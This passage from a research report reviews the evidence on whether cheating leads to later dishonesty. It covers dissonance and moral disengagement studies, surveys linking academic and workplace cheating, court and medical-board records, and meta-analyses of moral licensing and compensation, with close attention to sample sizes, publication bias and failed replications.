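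The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test whether $1 and $20 have different effects. It did compare instruction with choice, and in this test, the largest in humans, people who acted on instruction changed their attitudes as much as people who acted by choice. This counts against the plausible idea that an explicit instruction stops people from internalising an act. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell an AI model during training that cheating is allowed, relies on similar reasoning.

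### Excuses, inflated ability and forgetting

Dissonance theory does not specify how people persuade themselves that what they did was acceptable. From the 1980s, Albert Bandura described some of the ways in his account of moral disengagement, in which people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to their own actions. They use a mild word for what they did ("borrowing" an essay), blame whoever was in charge, point to others who do worse, or play down the harm.

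Some excuses apply more widely than others. "This exam was unfair" justifies copying in one exam, but "everybody does it" also justifies cheating on expenses and taxes. Spillover is more likely if rewarded cheating teaches people these broader excuses. People who morally disengage more easily behave worse on average. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel found a correlation of 0.28 with aggression among 17,776 children and young people, but a lasting disposition would also produce that correlation.

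Three experimental papers tried to show that cheating itself causes self-justification. In *Dishonest Deed, Clear Conscience* (2011), Shu, Gino and Bazerman reported four studies, two with imagined scenarios and two in which people could actually cheat. People who behaved dishonestly became more lenient about cheating and remembered less of the moral rules they had read, while people who behaved honestly became stricter and remembered the rules well. Mills found much the same pattern, and these studies have the same weakness as his wherever they compare people who chose to cheat with people who chose not to.

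Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely studied a different kind of self-deception in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011). Some participants took a test with the answers printed on the page. They scored higher than people without the answers, as one would expect if some of them looked. They then overestimated how well they would do on a further test without answers, even when overestimating cost them money. The same team later found that this overconfidence faded when people repeatedly took tests without answers, but returned after another chance to cheat. A student who believes she earned her grade feels no need to excuse cheating, so she could still disapprove of it as much as before. She could also keep cheating, because she would not notice how much she relied on it.

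Kouchaki and Gino (2016), in *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, reported nine studies with 2,109 participants. They found that people's memories of their own unethical acts became less clear and vivid than their memories of other acts, which they called unethical amnesia. They also claimed that this amnesia makes people more likely to be dishonest again, whereas most research on self-justification covers only what people think or remember.

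Francesca Gino co-authored all three papers. A Harvard investigation found manipulated data in four of her papers. These three are not among them, but for now independent evidence deserves more weight than any of the three.

The independent evidence on unethical amnesia is mostly unfavourable. *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions* (Stanley, Yang and De Brigard, 2018) reports a failed attempt to replicate the finding for imagined misdeeds. *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives* (Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval, 2020) reports an online experiment with real cheating. The 1,322 participants played a game in which they could lie for money, and three weeks later they had to recall what they had done. The wish to think well of themselves was not enough to make people forget their cheating. They were more likely to forget when doing so could help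 justify a further decision, such as whether to keep money they did not deserve.

The usual account, Kouchaki and Gino's, is that people forget their cheating and this leads them to cheat again. But Galeotti and colleagues' participants seem to have forgotten when forgetting was useful to them, so the new temptation may have come before the forgetting. If so, faded memories would accompany repeated dishonesty without being its original cause.

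### From a softer judgement to a later act

Even if cheating softens people's opinion of cheating in general, and not only of their own act, the effect on their later conduct could be very small, because attitudes predict behaviour imperfectly. As a guess, cheating might shift the general attitude by 0.26 standard deviations, the effect that held in the 2024 replication. If that attitude correlates with honest behaviour at 0.3, about as strongly as Honesty-Humility does with willingness to lie, and the correlation is entirely causal, cheating would change behaviour by about 0.08 standard deviations (0.26 × 0.3). An experiment would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

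Both numbers in this calculation are guesses, and the effect might be larger after years of rewarded cheating than after an hour in a laboratory. Cheating could also affect later conduct without changing attitudes, for example by teaching people that they are unlikely to get caught. An experiment that finds no change in attitudes therefore can't rule out spillover. Even if attitudes do change, a further test is needed to show that the change affects later conduct.

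## 1990s onwards: from cheating at school to cheating at work

The claim that students who cheat become employees who cheat comes mostly from surveys that ask the same people about both. In nearly all of them, people who admitted to more cheating in their studies also admitted to more dishonesty at work. As with the laboratory correlations, this pattern alone doesn't show whether cheating in school makes people more dishonest at work or whether a lasting trait leads to both.

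### The surveys behind the saying

In an early study, *The relationship between academic dishonesty and unethical business practices* (1993), Sims asked 60 MBA students about their dishonesty as undergraduates and in later jobs. Students who admitted to more kinds of dishonesty at college also tended to admit to more kinds at work, and the same was true of how serious the dishonesty was. The sample is too small to estimate the strength of the link precisely. A correlation of 0.4, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.59.

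Nonis and Swift (2001) surveyed 1,051 business students on six campuses and again found that those who cheated more in class were more often dishonest at work. Students who thought cheating was acceptable also cheated more. The sample was far larger than Sims's, but the students still reported their own conduct in both settings on one questionnaire.

In *Does Academic Dishonesty Relate to Unethical Behavior in Professional Practice?*, Harding, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) surveyed 130 engineering students who spent about half of each year in full-time jobs. The students recalled how often they had cheated in high school, then described a time they felt tempted to break a rule at work and what they did. Of those who had never cheated in high school, 37.5% broke the rule, compared with 63.6% of those who had cheated frequently.

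The published tables imply that these percentages represent 3 of 8 students and 7 of 11. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Harding and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small to establish statistical significance.

The missing answers make the result even harder to interpret. About 26 students said they had never cheated in high school, but only 8 of them reported what they did about a temptation at work, compared with 11 of the 13 frequent cheaters. If the students who left the question blank never broke a rule at work, then 3 of the 26 who had never cheated did so, against 7 of the 13 frequent cheaters, and the difference is large and statistically significant. But some of the students who left it blank had no job that year, and others may not have wanted to confess.

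Harding and colleagues also asked students what had tempted them at college and at work, which bears on whether cheating teaches people broad excuses. Some reasons came up in both settings, such as that the professor or the company deserved it. But the broad excuse "everyone does it" made up only 2 of 156 usable answers about college and 4 of 87 about work. The most common reason at college was a lack of time, while at work it was wanting or needing something. These are totals for the whole group, so we can't tell whether individual students used the same excuse in both settings.

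Mulisa and Ebessa (2021), in *The carryover effects of college dishonesty on the professional workplace dishonest behaviors*, reviewed 18 articles covering 6,223 participants in seven countries. They report a considerable association between dishonesty at college and at work in all but one article. They did not calculate an average correlation across the studies, and they searched only for peer-reviewed articles in English, so publication bias may have affected the review's findings.

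Some of the findings they cite as evidence of an association do not show one. One is Harding and colleagues' finding that similar numbers of students cheated at college and broke rules at work. The two groups could be similar in size without sharing any members. Another comes from Krueger (2014), in which more than half of the nursing students admitted to cheating both in the classroom and in clinical settings. If 75% of students cheated in class and 70% in clinics, about 53% would do both even if the two were unrelated (0.75 × 0.70).

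Mulisa and Ebessa acknowledge that nearly all the studies relied on self-reports and so can't establish cause and effect. They also say there is no guarantee that academic integrity at college will make people more trustworthy at work. They are much less cautious in their policy advice, where they treat tolerance of cheating at college as a way of producing dishonest employees.

In 2012, a University of Minnesota meta-analysis of research on more than 1,500 people gave the saying more publicity. The press release on Newswise called the relationship between dishonesty at college and at work "very large", but gave no coefficient. *Students who cheat become adults who cheat* (eCampus News, 2012) quotes Nathan Kuncel, a co-author of the meta-analysis, as saying that the behaviour "tends to carry over". According to the release, a stable underlying trait might explain both kinds of cheating, whereas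 the eCampus News headline suggests that cheating changes students.

A sample of 1,500 is large enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.04, but that precision doesn't help decide between the two interpretations.

### How a trait can explain the correlation

Suppose a stable trait correlates at 0.6 with cheating at school and at 0.6 with cheating at work, and neither kind of cheating affects the other. If the other influences on each kind of cheating are unrelated to the trait and to each other, the two kinds correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 because they share only the trait. In this example, stopping all copying at school would have no effect on cheating at work.

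Now suppose the correlation between cheating at school and cheating at work is 0.45, and the trait still correlates at 0.6 with each. The trait alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which leaves 0.09 unexplained. If school cheating causes the rest, an extra standard deviation of it raises cheating at work by 0.09 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.14 standard deviations. So a correlation that looks strong may include only a small causal effect.

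In practice, researchers can't observe the trait and have to estimate it with an imperfect questionnaire. The Honesty-Humility questionnaire discussed earlier had a reliability of 0.74, so it would correlate with each kind of cheating at 0.6 × √0.74 = 0.52. Even if there were no causal effect, adjusting for the questionnaire would leave an apparent effect of (0.36 − 0.266) / (1 − 0.266) = 0.13. That is almost the same as the real effect in the previous example, so researchers can't reliably use statistical adjustment to distinguish a real effect from an apparent one.

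A value of 0.6 seems plausible for a good survey. It is higher than the 0.48 that the 1920s tests of schoolchildren imply for any single act, but a survey usually asks about many acts over several years.

Several personality traits correlate with cheating at college, but no single trait in the research has a correlation close to 0.6. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020) is a meta-analysis of 75 samples with more than 27,000 participants. The last column below shows the correlation between cheating at college and cheating at work that each characteristic would produce if it were equally strongly linked to both.

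| Characteristic | Correlation with academic dishonesty | Correlation it would produce between college and work |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to excuse bad behaviour | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Impulsivity | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in academic ability | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Morality | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The characteristics overlap, so we can't add up the last column, but several together could produce a larger correlation than any one of them. Confidence in academic ability may matter only at college, because students who expect to fail have more to gain from cheating. Cheating could also partly cause the tendency to make excuses, as dissonance theory would predict, and adjusting for that tendency could then hide some real spillover.

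Similar traits predict misconduct at work. *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (2007) reported that agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable employees misbehave less towards both colleagues and their employer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and linked psychopathy to misconduct at work.

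Lucas and Friedrich (2005) took a more direct approach by giving college students integrity tests, which employers use to screen job applicants for the risk of theft and other misconduct. The scores correlated moderately to strongly with the students' self-reported cheating. We would expect this if one disposition lies behind misconduct in both settings. But, as with Honesty-Humility, a low score could partly result from past cheating.

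### Two answers from the same person

Differences in candour can inflate these correlations further. If candour is independent of the trait and correlates at 0.4 with each answer, it adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the correlation in the earlier example from 0.36 to 0.52. A survey could therefore show a correlation above 0.5 even if there were no spillover.

In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues found that integrity test scores correlated at 0.42 with misconduct that employees reported themselves, but at only 0.11 with misconduct reported by other people and 0.15 with misconduct in employee records. The lower figures may be too low, since colleagues and records miss a lot of misconduct, but the gap is large enough to be a reason to distrust correlations between two self-reports of misconduct.

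Lucas and Friedrich's results held up after they controlled for similar question formats, for measuring both variables at the same time, and for students' wish to look good, so a shared questionnaire probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. But students reported their own cheating, and the usual scales for the wish to look good measure candour imperfectly.

Another problem with asking about past conduct is that an employee who now regards padding expenses as normal may be more likely to remember copying at school, or to call it cheating. Present dishonesty would then affect reports of past dishonesty, whereas researchers want to measure the effect of past dishonesty on present dishonesty.

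### The Russian panel

Evgeniia Shmeleva, Igor Chirikov and Prashant Loyalka avoided relying on memory by questioning Russian engineering students before they started work and again afterwards. Shmeleva presented the results at a seminar, and they appear in HSE University's *How Academic Dishonesty Seeps into the Workplace*.

The researchers randomly selected 34 universities, then up to three departments in each and up to three study groups per department. They surveyed students at the start of their third year in 2015, at the end of their fourth year in 2016, and eight months after graduation in 2018. The analysis covers 1,134 graduates.

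In 2016, the students said what a teacher should do about a student who copies in an exam and about one who plagiarises. The five options ranged from doing nothing to failing the student and reporting the case to the dean. In 2018, the graduates answered similar questions about an employee who hides mistakes and one who passes off someone else's work as their own, with dismissal as the harshest penalty. The researchers classed people as intolerant if they chose either of the two harshest penalties.

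Students who were intolerant of plagiarism were later more likely to be intolerant of both kinds of dishonesty at work. Intolerance of copying in exams did not predict intolerance of either kind. The researchers suggest this may be because copying is so common. If hardly any students want to punish copying severely, the survey has too few intolerant students to compare with the rest and could miss a real link.

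The survey found a link for plagiarism but not for copying, which makes a general taste for harsh punishment less likely as the whole explanation. Some people would choose severe penalties for both students and employees whatever they thought of dishonesty, but their answers should have produced a link for copying too. This reasoning depends on whether the survey could have detected such a link.

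Many students found the 2016 questions difficult to answer. The researchers classed them as tolerant, reasoning that they wanted to know more about the circumstances and that people who judge cheating by its circumstances tend to be more tolerant of it. Some may just have had no opinion. Grouping all these students with those who wanted little or no punishment makes the results harder to interpret.

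Also, only 55% of the original students took part in the third survey. The sample's social background and university entrance exam scores did not change significantly, but the graduates who left the panel could still have differed in how they regarded dishonesty.

The most serious limitation is that the results concern attitudes, not behavior. A student can copy often and still think that teachers should punish copying, and a graduate who wants dishonest colleagues dismissed may hide her own mistakes. A lasting attitude would also produce the same link between 2016 and 2018 even if university had no effect on it. Shmeleva argues that universities should make students intolerant of cheating so that they take this attitude to work. This assumes that changing the attitude at university would change it at work, which the panel did not test. HSE University described the results as preliminary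 because they had not been peer reviewed, and no journal version appears to have followed.

HSE University has also published a survey of 3,717 economics and management students at eight Russian universities. Its author, Maloshonok, argues that students who get away with cheating once are more likely to cheat next time. A single survey can't show this escalation, because students who would have cheated repeatedly anyway also have to get away with it a first time.

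### Plagiarism software, court rulings and medical files

Plagiarism software can identify students who would not admit to cheating. Martin and colleagues (2009) measured actual plagiarism in student work and compared it with questionnaire scores for integrity and workplace deviance. They claimed that actual academic dishonesty was related to potential workplace deviance, but Mulisa and Ebessa list this study as the only one of their 18 articles that did not find a considerable association. Either way, a questionnaire score for potential deviance is weak evidence of how someone behaves in a job.

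*A Few Bad Apples?* (2026), a much larger study by Zhuang Liu, Wenwei Peng and Shaoda Wang, combines evidence of cheating with official records of later conduct. The researchers used plagiarism-detection algorithms on half a million Chinese graduate dissertations and checked that plagiarism was related to behaviour on honesty tests with real incentives. Much of the plagiarism had gone undetected until then, so it comes close to rewarded cheating.

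The plagiarists were more likely to enter the public sector and to advance in it. Judges who had plagiarised issued more preferential rulings and attracted more appeals than other judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain this. The gap narrowed when courts livestreamed trials, which suggests that judges with a dishonest past respond to scrutiny.

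This is much better evidence that academic dishonesty predicts conduct at work than a questionnaire on which people admit to both kinds of cheating. It still doesn't show that plagiarism made anyone a worse judge. Although the courts assigned cases at random, the students chose whether to plagiarise, and a student with few scruples might have become the same kind of judge even if she hadn't.

Career choice creates a further difficulty. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang found that Indian students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs, though two-player cheating games and attitudes to corruption did not consistently predict this preference. In *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, Gans-Morse (2022) found that students at an elite law academy in Ukraine who wanted to be judges, prosecutors or investigators were more willing to cheat or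 bribe in experimental games than those who planned to go into private practice.

If dishonest students choose jobs with more opportunities for corruption, school cheating will predict misconduct at work more strongly than a shared trait alone would. Liu and his colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing judges with other judges, which holds occupation constant.

Records from medical schools and medical boards make it possible to follow people for much longer. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 disciplined physicians with 469 others who had attended the same schools at about the same time. Researchers searched the physicians' student files for signs of unprofessional behaviour without knowing who had later been disciplined. They found such signs in 39.1% of the disciplined group and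 19.2% of the comparison group. After adjustment for sex, specialty, entrance scores and failed courses, students with such signs had about three times the odds of later discipline (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8).

The study avoids self-reports and faulty memories, but most of what it measured was not dishonesty. The researchers sorted unprofessional behaviour into eight types, and none of them was cheating. The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic, which appeared in the files of 20 disciplined physicians and 4 of the others. The later violations were also mixed, with drug or alcohol use accounting for 15% and fraud or inappropriate billing for 3%. Nor had the students got away with their behaviour, since someone at the medical school had noticed it and written it down.

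Papadakis and colleagues attribute 26% of disciplinary actions to unprofessional behaviour in medical school. They calculated this as 0.391 × (3.0 − 1) / 3.0, treating the odds ratio as a relative risk. Eliminating such behaviour would prevent that share of disciplinary actions only if the behaviour caused the later violations.

Disciplinary action is also rare. Papadakis and colleagues put the national rate at 0.3%. If that rate applied to these schools, about 0.6% of the unprofessional students and 0.2% of the others would face discipline.

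### Designs that come nearer to cause

When researchers cannot assign students at random, they need something that changes how much students cheat without selecting different kinds of students. Honour codes, under which students promise not to cheat and often help enforce the rules, are one candidate. Mulisa and Ebessa cite research that found somewhat less cheating at colleges with such codes, but students choose their colleges, and honest students may prefer one with an honour code.

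McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (1996) surveyed business people who had attended one of two colleges, only one of which had an honour code. The honour code's link to misconduct depended on how strongly the person's employer implemented its own code of conduct. But the two colleges differ in many other ways, and the misconduct was self-reported.

An honour code might also reduce cheating at college without affecting behaviour afterwards. Lucas and Friedrich suggest that students who obey a code only because they fear its penalties may not continue to behave well at work.

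Changes in exam supervision would make a better test, especially if an education authority introduced cameras in randomly chosen schools first. Suppose the cameras reduce the share of students who cheat from 50% to 20%, and successful cheating makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to be dishonest in a later test. Later dishonesty would differ by only 0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points between students in schools with and without cameras. If the rates of later dishonesty were 20% and 23%, researchers would need about 2,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if students in the same school behave alike.

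The later test would have to put everyone in the same situation. Students who cheat successfully get better marks, which may lead to jobs with larger expense accounts. They might then steal more because they have more opportunity, even if their honesty has not changed. Giving all the former students the same die-roll task would avoid this problem, but using workplace records would not.

Researchers could also compare students whose teachers pushed them just over a pass mark, by mistake or out of generosity, with similar students who just failed. This would show the effect of an undeserved reward but not of cheating, since the students themselves may have done nothing wrong.

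No study appears to have used changes in exam supervision or inflated marks to measure honesty later in life, and none appears to have followed students who cheated with AI into employment and measured their honesty there. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the first students to have it for nearly all of a four-year degree graduated only in 2026. More generally, *Morality in careers* (2025), a systematic review, describes the role of individual morality in career development as underexamined.

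A useful study of AI-assisted cheating could compare universities that return to supervised exams at different times. It would have to distinguish students who broke clear rules by using AI from those who used it when the rules were vague or allowed it. Only the first group cheated, and a survey that measured only AI use would mix the two.

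## 2001 onwards: what people do after a good deed and after a bad one

Students choose whether to copy, so even the best records of their later careers can't show how copying affected them. In a laboratory, psychologists can decide at random who does something wrong and then see how everyone behaves next. They have run such experiments since the 1960s, and interest grew after 2001, though more of the experiments begin with a good deed than a bad one.

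In 2024, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled these experiments in two meta-analyses. The basic design is always the same. Some participants, chosen at random, do something good or bad, or they remember or imagine doing it. A control group does something neutral or nothing at all. Everyone then gets the same chance to behave well or badly, such as a request for a donation or a test on which they can cheat. The difference between the groups in this second act is the effect of the first act, and it can take four forms:

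| First act | Worse than the control group afterwards | Better than the control group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good deed | Moral licensing | Positive consistency |
| Bad deed | Negative consistency | Moral compensation |

Only negative consistency would mean that cheating leads to more cheating. Moral licensing, which is far better known, is about what people do after a good deed, although its name makes it sound like a theory of how dishonesty spreads. It predicts that a student who volunteers in the morning is more likely to copy in the afternoon, but makes no prediction about a student who copied in the morning.

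The most common explanation of licensing even suggests that copying would make her behave better. In the moral credits model, people keep a balance of good and bad deeds. If a good deed raises it above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, they allow themselves a lapse, and if a bad deed lowers it below that level, they do something good to restore it. A second explanation, moral credentials, is that a good deed changes how people see their next act. Someone who has just rejected a sexist remark can hire a man without seeing the choice as sexist. This has no obvious equivalent for cheating, since having cheated hardly makes the next questionable act look more innocent. Negative consistency fits best with self-perception theory, in which people infer from their own cheating that honesty doesn't matter much to them.

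Studies need a neutral control group to show whether the good deed or the bad one changed behavior. Suppose that people who remember a good deed give $3 to charity and people who remember a bad one give $4. If a neutral group also gives $4, remembering the good deed reduced giving, which is licensing. If the neutral group gives $3, remembering the bad deed increased giving, which is compensation. Some studies of licensing compared good deeds only with bad ones, so we can't tell which effect occurred. Ferguson and colleagues left such studies out.

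### Three experiments and their replications

Monin and Miller (2001) started the modern interest in moral licensing. In one of their experiments, people who had disagreed with openly sexist statements were afterwards more likely to recommend a man for a traditionally male job (described in Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017, *Moral licensing*). In another, people who had chosen a Black woman in an imaginary hiring task were then more willing to prefer a White man for a second job (summarised in *Revisiting moral licensing*).

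The original effect size was 0.87. In a project called Many Labs 3, a group of laboratories repeated the research with more than 3,000 participants and found an effect of 0.15. That counts as a successful replication, but an experiment would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

A later preregistered replication by Qinyu Xiao and colleagues was less favourable. Chambers (2024) titled the recommendation to publish it *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. A reviewer, Štěpán Bahník, wondered whether the task's meaning had changed. Twenty years earlier, participants may have felt they were choosing the best applicant despite her race or sex, whereas now they may feel they are choosing her because of it. The choice might then do less to show that they are unprejudiced. This is plausible, but nobody measured how the original participants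 saw their choice.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked people to write stories about themselves. Those who had to use words such as "caring" and "generous" gave less to charity than those who had to use "greedy" and "disloyal", a pattern called moral licensing. Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated the experiment with 105 students, 150 students and 940 people online, and none of the three attempts confirmed the original result (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). Ferguson and colleagues point out that another team used the same writing task in 2009 and found positive consistency, meaning that people became more generous.

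Mazar and Zhong (2010) came closest to this report's subject, because they measured dishonesty after a good deed. People who had shopped from a range of environmentally friendly products were more likely to lie and steal money in a later task than people who had shopped from a conventional range. The cheating experiment had 81 participants and an effect size of about 0.5. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová tested the same idea on 1,274 people and found no effect.

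### The shrinking average

The average effect of moral licensing seemed reliable even as individual findings failed to replicate. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch obtained 0.32 from 106 effects.

These averages come from small studies. Blanken and colleagues' 91 studies had about 81 participants each, or roughly 40 per group. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.31 only a little over a quarter of the time. That makes publication bias a concern, and Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

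Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data after correcting some mistakes. Mazar and Zhong had mislabelled standard errors as standard deviations, and the meta-analysts had used them as labelled. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. With 40 people per group, the mistake multiplies the effect size by √40, or about 6.3, so an effect of about 0.5 had entered the meta-analysis as two effects of 3.2 and 3.5. After these and other corrections, the average effect was 0.27.

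Kuper and Bott then used two methods to correct for publication bias. Without this bias, small and large studies should find the same effect on average. If small studies are published mainly when their results are impressive, they will show larger effects. The first method, PET-PEESE, fits a line relating effect size to study precision and extends it to estimate the effect in a study so large that it has no sampling error. The second, a selection model, estimates how much less likely null results are to be published and uses this to estimate the true average effect.

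The corrected estimates were −0.05 and 0.18, where a positive number means licensing. Kuper and Bott thought the first could be too low and the second too high, but they concluded that publication bias had probably inflated the effect.

Another problem with the earlier meta-analyses was that they included only studies in which the researchers had predicted licensing. Ferguson and colleagues' first meta-analysis covers experiments that began with a good deed, whatever the researchers expected. Across 217 effects and 31,242 participants, the average effect was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

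That near-zero average combines two opposite results. Experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" technique found positive consistency: people who agreed to a small request to help were later more willing to agree to a larger one, with an effect size of 0.44. Licensing appeared only when the second act was a bad one, such as cheating, with an average effect size of about 0.24 across 67 effects (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33).

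But this licensing effect shrinks to almost nothing after correction. Ferguson and colleagues fitted a line in which the expected effect is −0.04 plus 1.34 times the standard error. A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, so its expected effect is 0.25, almost exactly the average they found. With 500 people per group, the standard error is 0.06 and the expected effect is only 0.04. The selection model gave 0.004. Ferguson and colleagues don't take the corrected numbers literally, because both methods can correct too much when studies are small and their results vary widely. They advise other researchers to assume that the true effect is smaller than 0.24.

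Repeating a random sample of the published experiments is a more direct check than statistical corrections, which are guesses about missing studies. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues did this in *Moral Licensing* with the help of 22 doctoral students. They started with 224 articles, found about 110 experiments they could repeat online, and selected some at random. For each one, they preregistered the analysis and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original. The selected experiments covered 25 findings, since some tested more than one claim.

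| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Positive consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, both involving dishonest or immoral acts, and one was only marginally significant. In the clearer case, people under-reported their income more when they had earned it from a platform with a social purpose. If none of the 25 effects tested were real, we would still expect about one significant result by chance, so one clear result is weak evidence for licensing. The five cases of consistency, which concerned charitable giving and environmental behaviour, are harder to attribute to chance.

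Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that if the effects in the replications are the true ones, a typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting its effect. Yet nearly three-quarters of the original findings showed licensing. Selective publication or flexible analysis could explain this gap, but bad luck in the replications can't easily explain it.

### Does licensing need an audience?

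In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a less damaging explanation for the failed replications. They argue that people behave worse after a good deed because others now think well of them, and that online replications miss the effect because nobody is watching. They collected 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared them by whether other people could see what the participants did, excluding from this comparison 35 experiments they could not classify. Participants counted as observed if they answered an experimenter directly, but not if they were alone at a computer.

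Licensing had an effect size of 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Correcting for publication bias reduced these estimates to 0.51 and −0.01. The data were about nine times as probable with an effect as without one for observed participants, while for unobserved participants the ratio was about the same in favor of no effect.

This fits the results of Donnelly and colleagues' online replications. However, the experiments were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved. Face-to-face and online experiments may also differ in age, size or task, and a correction for publication bias may not work equally well for both. If licensing depends on reputation, it should be stronger when the same people see both acts than when each act has a separate audience. Ferguson and colleagues tested this, but the difference was not significant. Only 28 of their effects came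 from experiments with separate audiences, so they could have missed a real difference. A large experiment that randomly varied whether anyone was watching would settle whether being watched affects licensing.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing has little to do with the cheating that matters here, because a student who copies in secret or a participant who lies about a die roll has no audience for the dishonest act. The same reasoning may apply to compensation, although they did not study it. Someone whose cheating went unnoticed has no damaged reputation to repair, so if she makes amends, it must be for her own peace of mind.

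### After a bad deed

Ferguson and colleagues' second meta-analysis bears much more directly on whether cheating leads to more cheating. It covers 132 effects from 14,443 participants in experiments that began with a bad deed.

After a bad deed, participants who had a chance to do good did more of it than the control group (effect size 0.27, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.37). In Carlsmith and Gross (1969), for example, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were later more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. When participants instead had a chance to do something wrong, the first bad deed made no difference on average (effect size −0.02, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.24, where negative numbers mean more wrongdoing). Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable negative consistency, in which one bad deed leads to worse behavior later, under any condition they examined.

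Publication bias may have inflated the compensation effect too. The two corrections reduced it from 0.27 to −0.01 and 0.12, although they may again have corrected too much. Compensation was somewhat weaker when people had to do something real (0.16) than when they only said what they would do (0.30), but the difference could be due to chance.

Compensating for a bad deed, if people really do it, is different from becoming honest again. An employee who pads her expenses and then gives money to a food bank feels she has made up for the lie, but she may pad them again next month. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, in which people did more good after a bad deed but did not do less wrong.

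Neither of the main theories predicts this pattern. On the moral credits model, a worse misdeed should lead to more compensation, but the effect was about the same whether people had done something wrong (0.25) or had merely failed to help (0.27). Self-perception theory predicts negative consistency when the two acts are similar and when people really performed the first one, but the average result in those cases was also compensation. In most of these comparisons, however, the second act was good, so they hardly test whether one kind of cheating leads to a similar kind.

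### What the average leaves open

The estimate for later wrongdoing rests on only 18 effects, and its interval is wide. If 30% of the control group lied in the second task, the interval would allow for a first bad deed raising that share to about 41% or lowering it to about 22%.

This rules out a medium-sized average effect of 0.5 in either direction, at least in experiments like these, but not the smaller effects that seem more likely. The earlier calculations suggested that losing half a standard deviation of general honesty would worsen conduct on any one test by 0.24, and that a softer opinion of cheating might worsen it by about 0.08. Both values lie inside the interval, although 0.24 is close to its limit of 0.28. The typical experiment of the 18 had only about 72 participants, so it would have detected an effect of 0.2 about one time in seven.

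Ferguson and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, later behaviour would get worse by more than 0.2 in about a third of experiments and better by more than 0.2 in slightly fewer. This estimate is rough because there are so few results, but it means that negative consistency could be common in some situations even though it is absent on average.

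Few of the first acts resemble rewarded cheating. Of the 132 effects, 29 came from experiments in which people remembered a bad deed and 19 from experiments in which they imagined one. The memory experiments test the effect of being reminded of a bad deed, not of doing one. Researchers choose at random whom to ask for a memory, so both groups have about the same history of misdeeds. If past cheating had made everyone less honest, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

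In the other 84 cases people did perform the first act, but it was often very different from cheating. Some experiments used the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which the researcher makes a request so large that people refuse, then makes a smaller one. Refusing to give up a great deal of time for a good cause counts as the bad deed, but it brings no reward except the time saved, breaks no rule, and happens in front of the person who asked. People in these experiments therefore had no chance to learn that breaking rules can be rewarded, as a student might after copying unnoticed and getting a better grade.

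### Experiments on both sides

Cornelissen and colleagues (2013) asked people to remember something unethical they had done. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract moral values later shared less money with another person and cheated more than people who remembered something neutral (negative consistency). Those who thought about its immediate consequences shared more and cheated less (compensation). *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Mullen and Monin, reports a similar pattern more widely. People tend to act consistently with a past act when they connect it to their values, and to do the opposite when they think about it concretely.

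Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that focused people on their identity with those that focused them on the act, and found compensation after both, with effects of 0.18 and 0.24. So the distinction doesn't seem to hold generally, though it may matter in particular tasks. If it did, a teacher who makes a pupil reflect on what copying implies about her values might do harm, while one who points to the classmates she disadvantaged might do some good.

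The best-known experiment in favour of negative consistency is Gino, Norton and Ariely's study of counterfeit sunglasses (2010). They gave women genuine designer sunglasses to wear, telling some that the glasses were real and others that they were fake. The women then did the matrix task and were paid according to the scores they reported. Roughly 70% of those who thought they were wearing fakes claimed more than they had solved, compared with roughly 30% of those who thought their glasses were real. The researchers concluded that wearing a fake makes people feel less authentic, which leads them to cheat.

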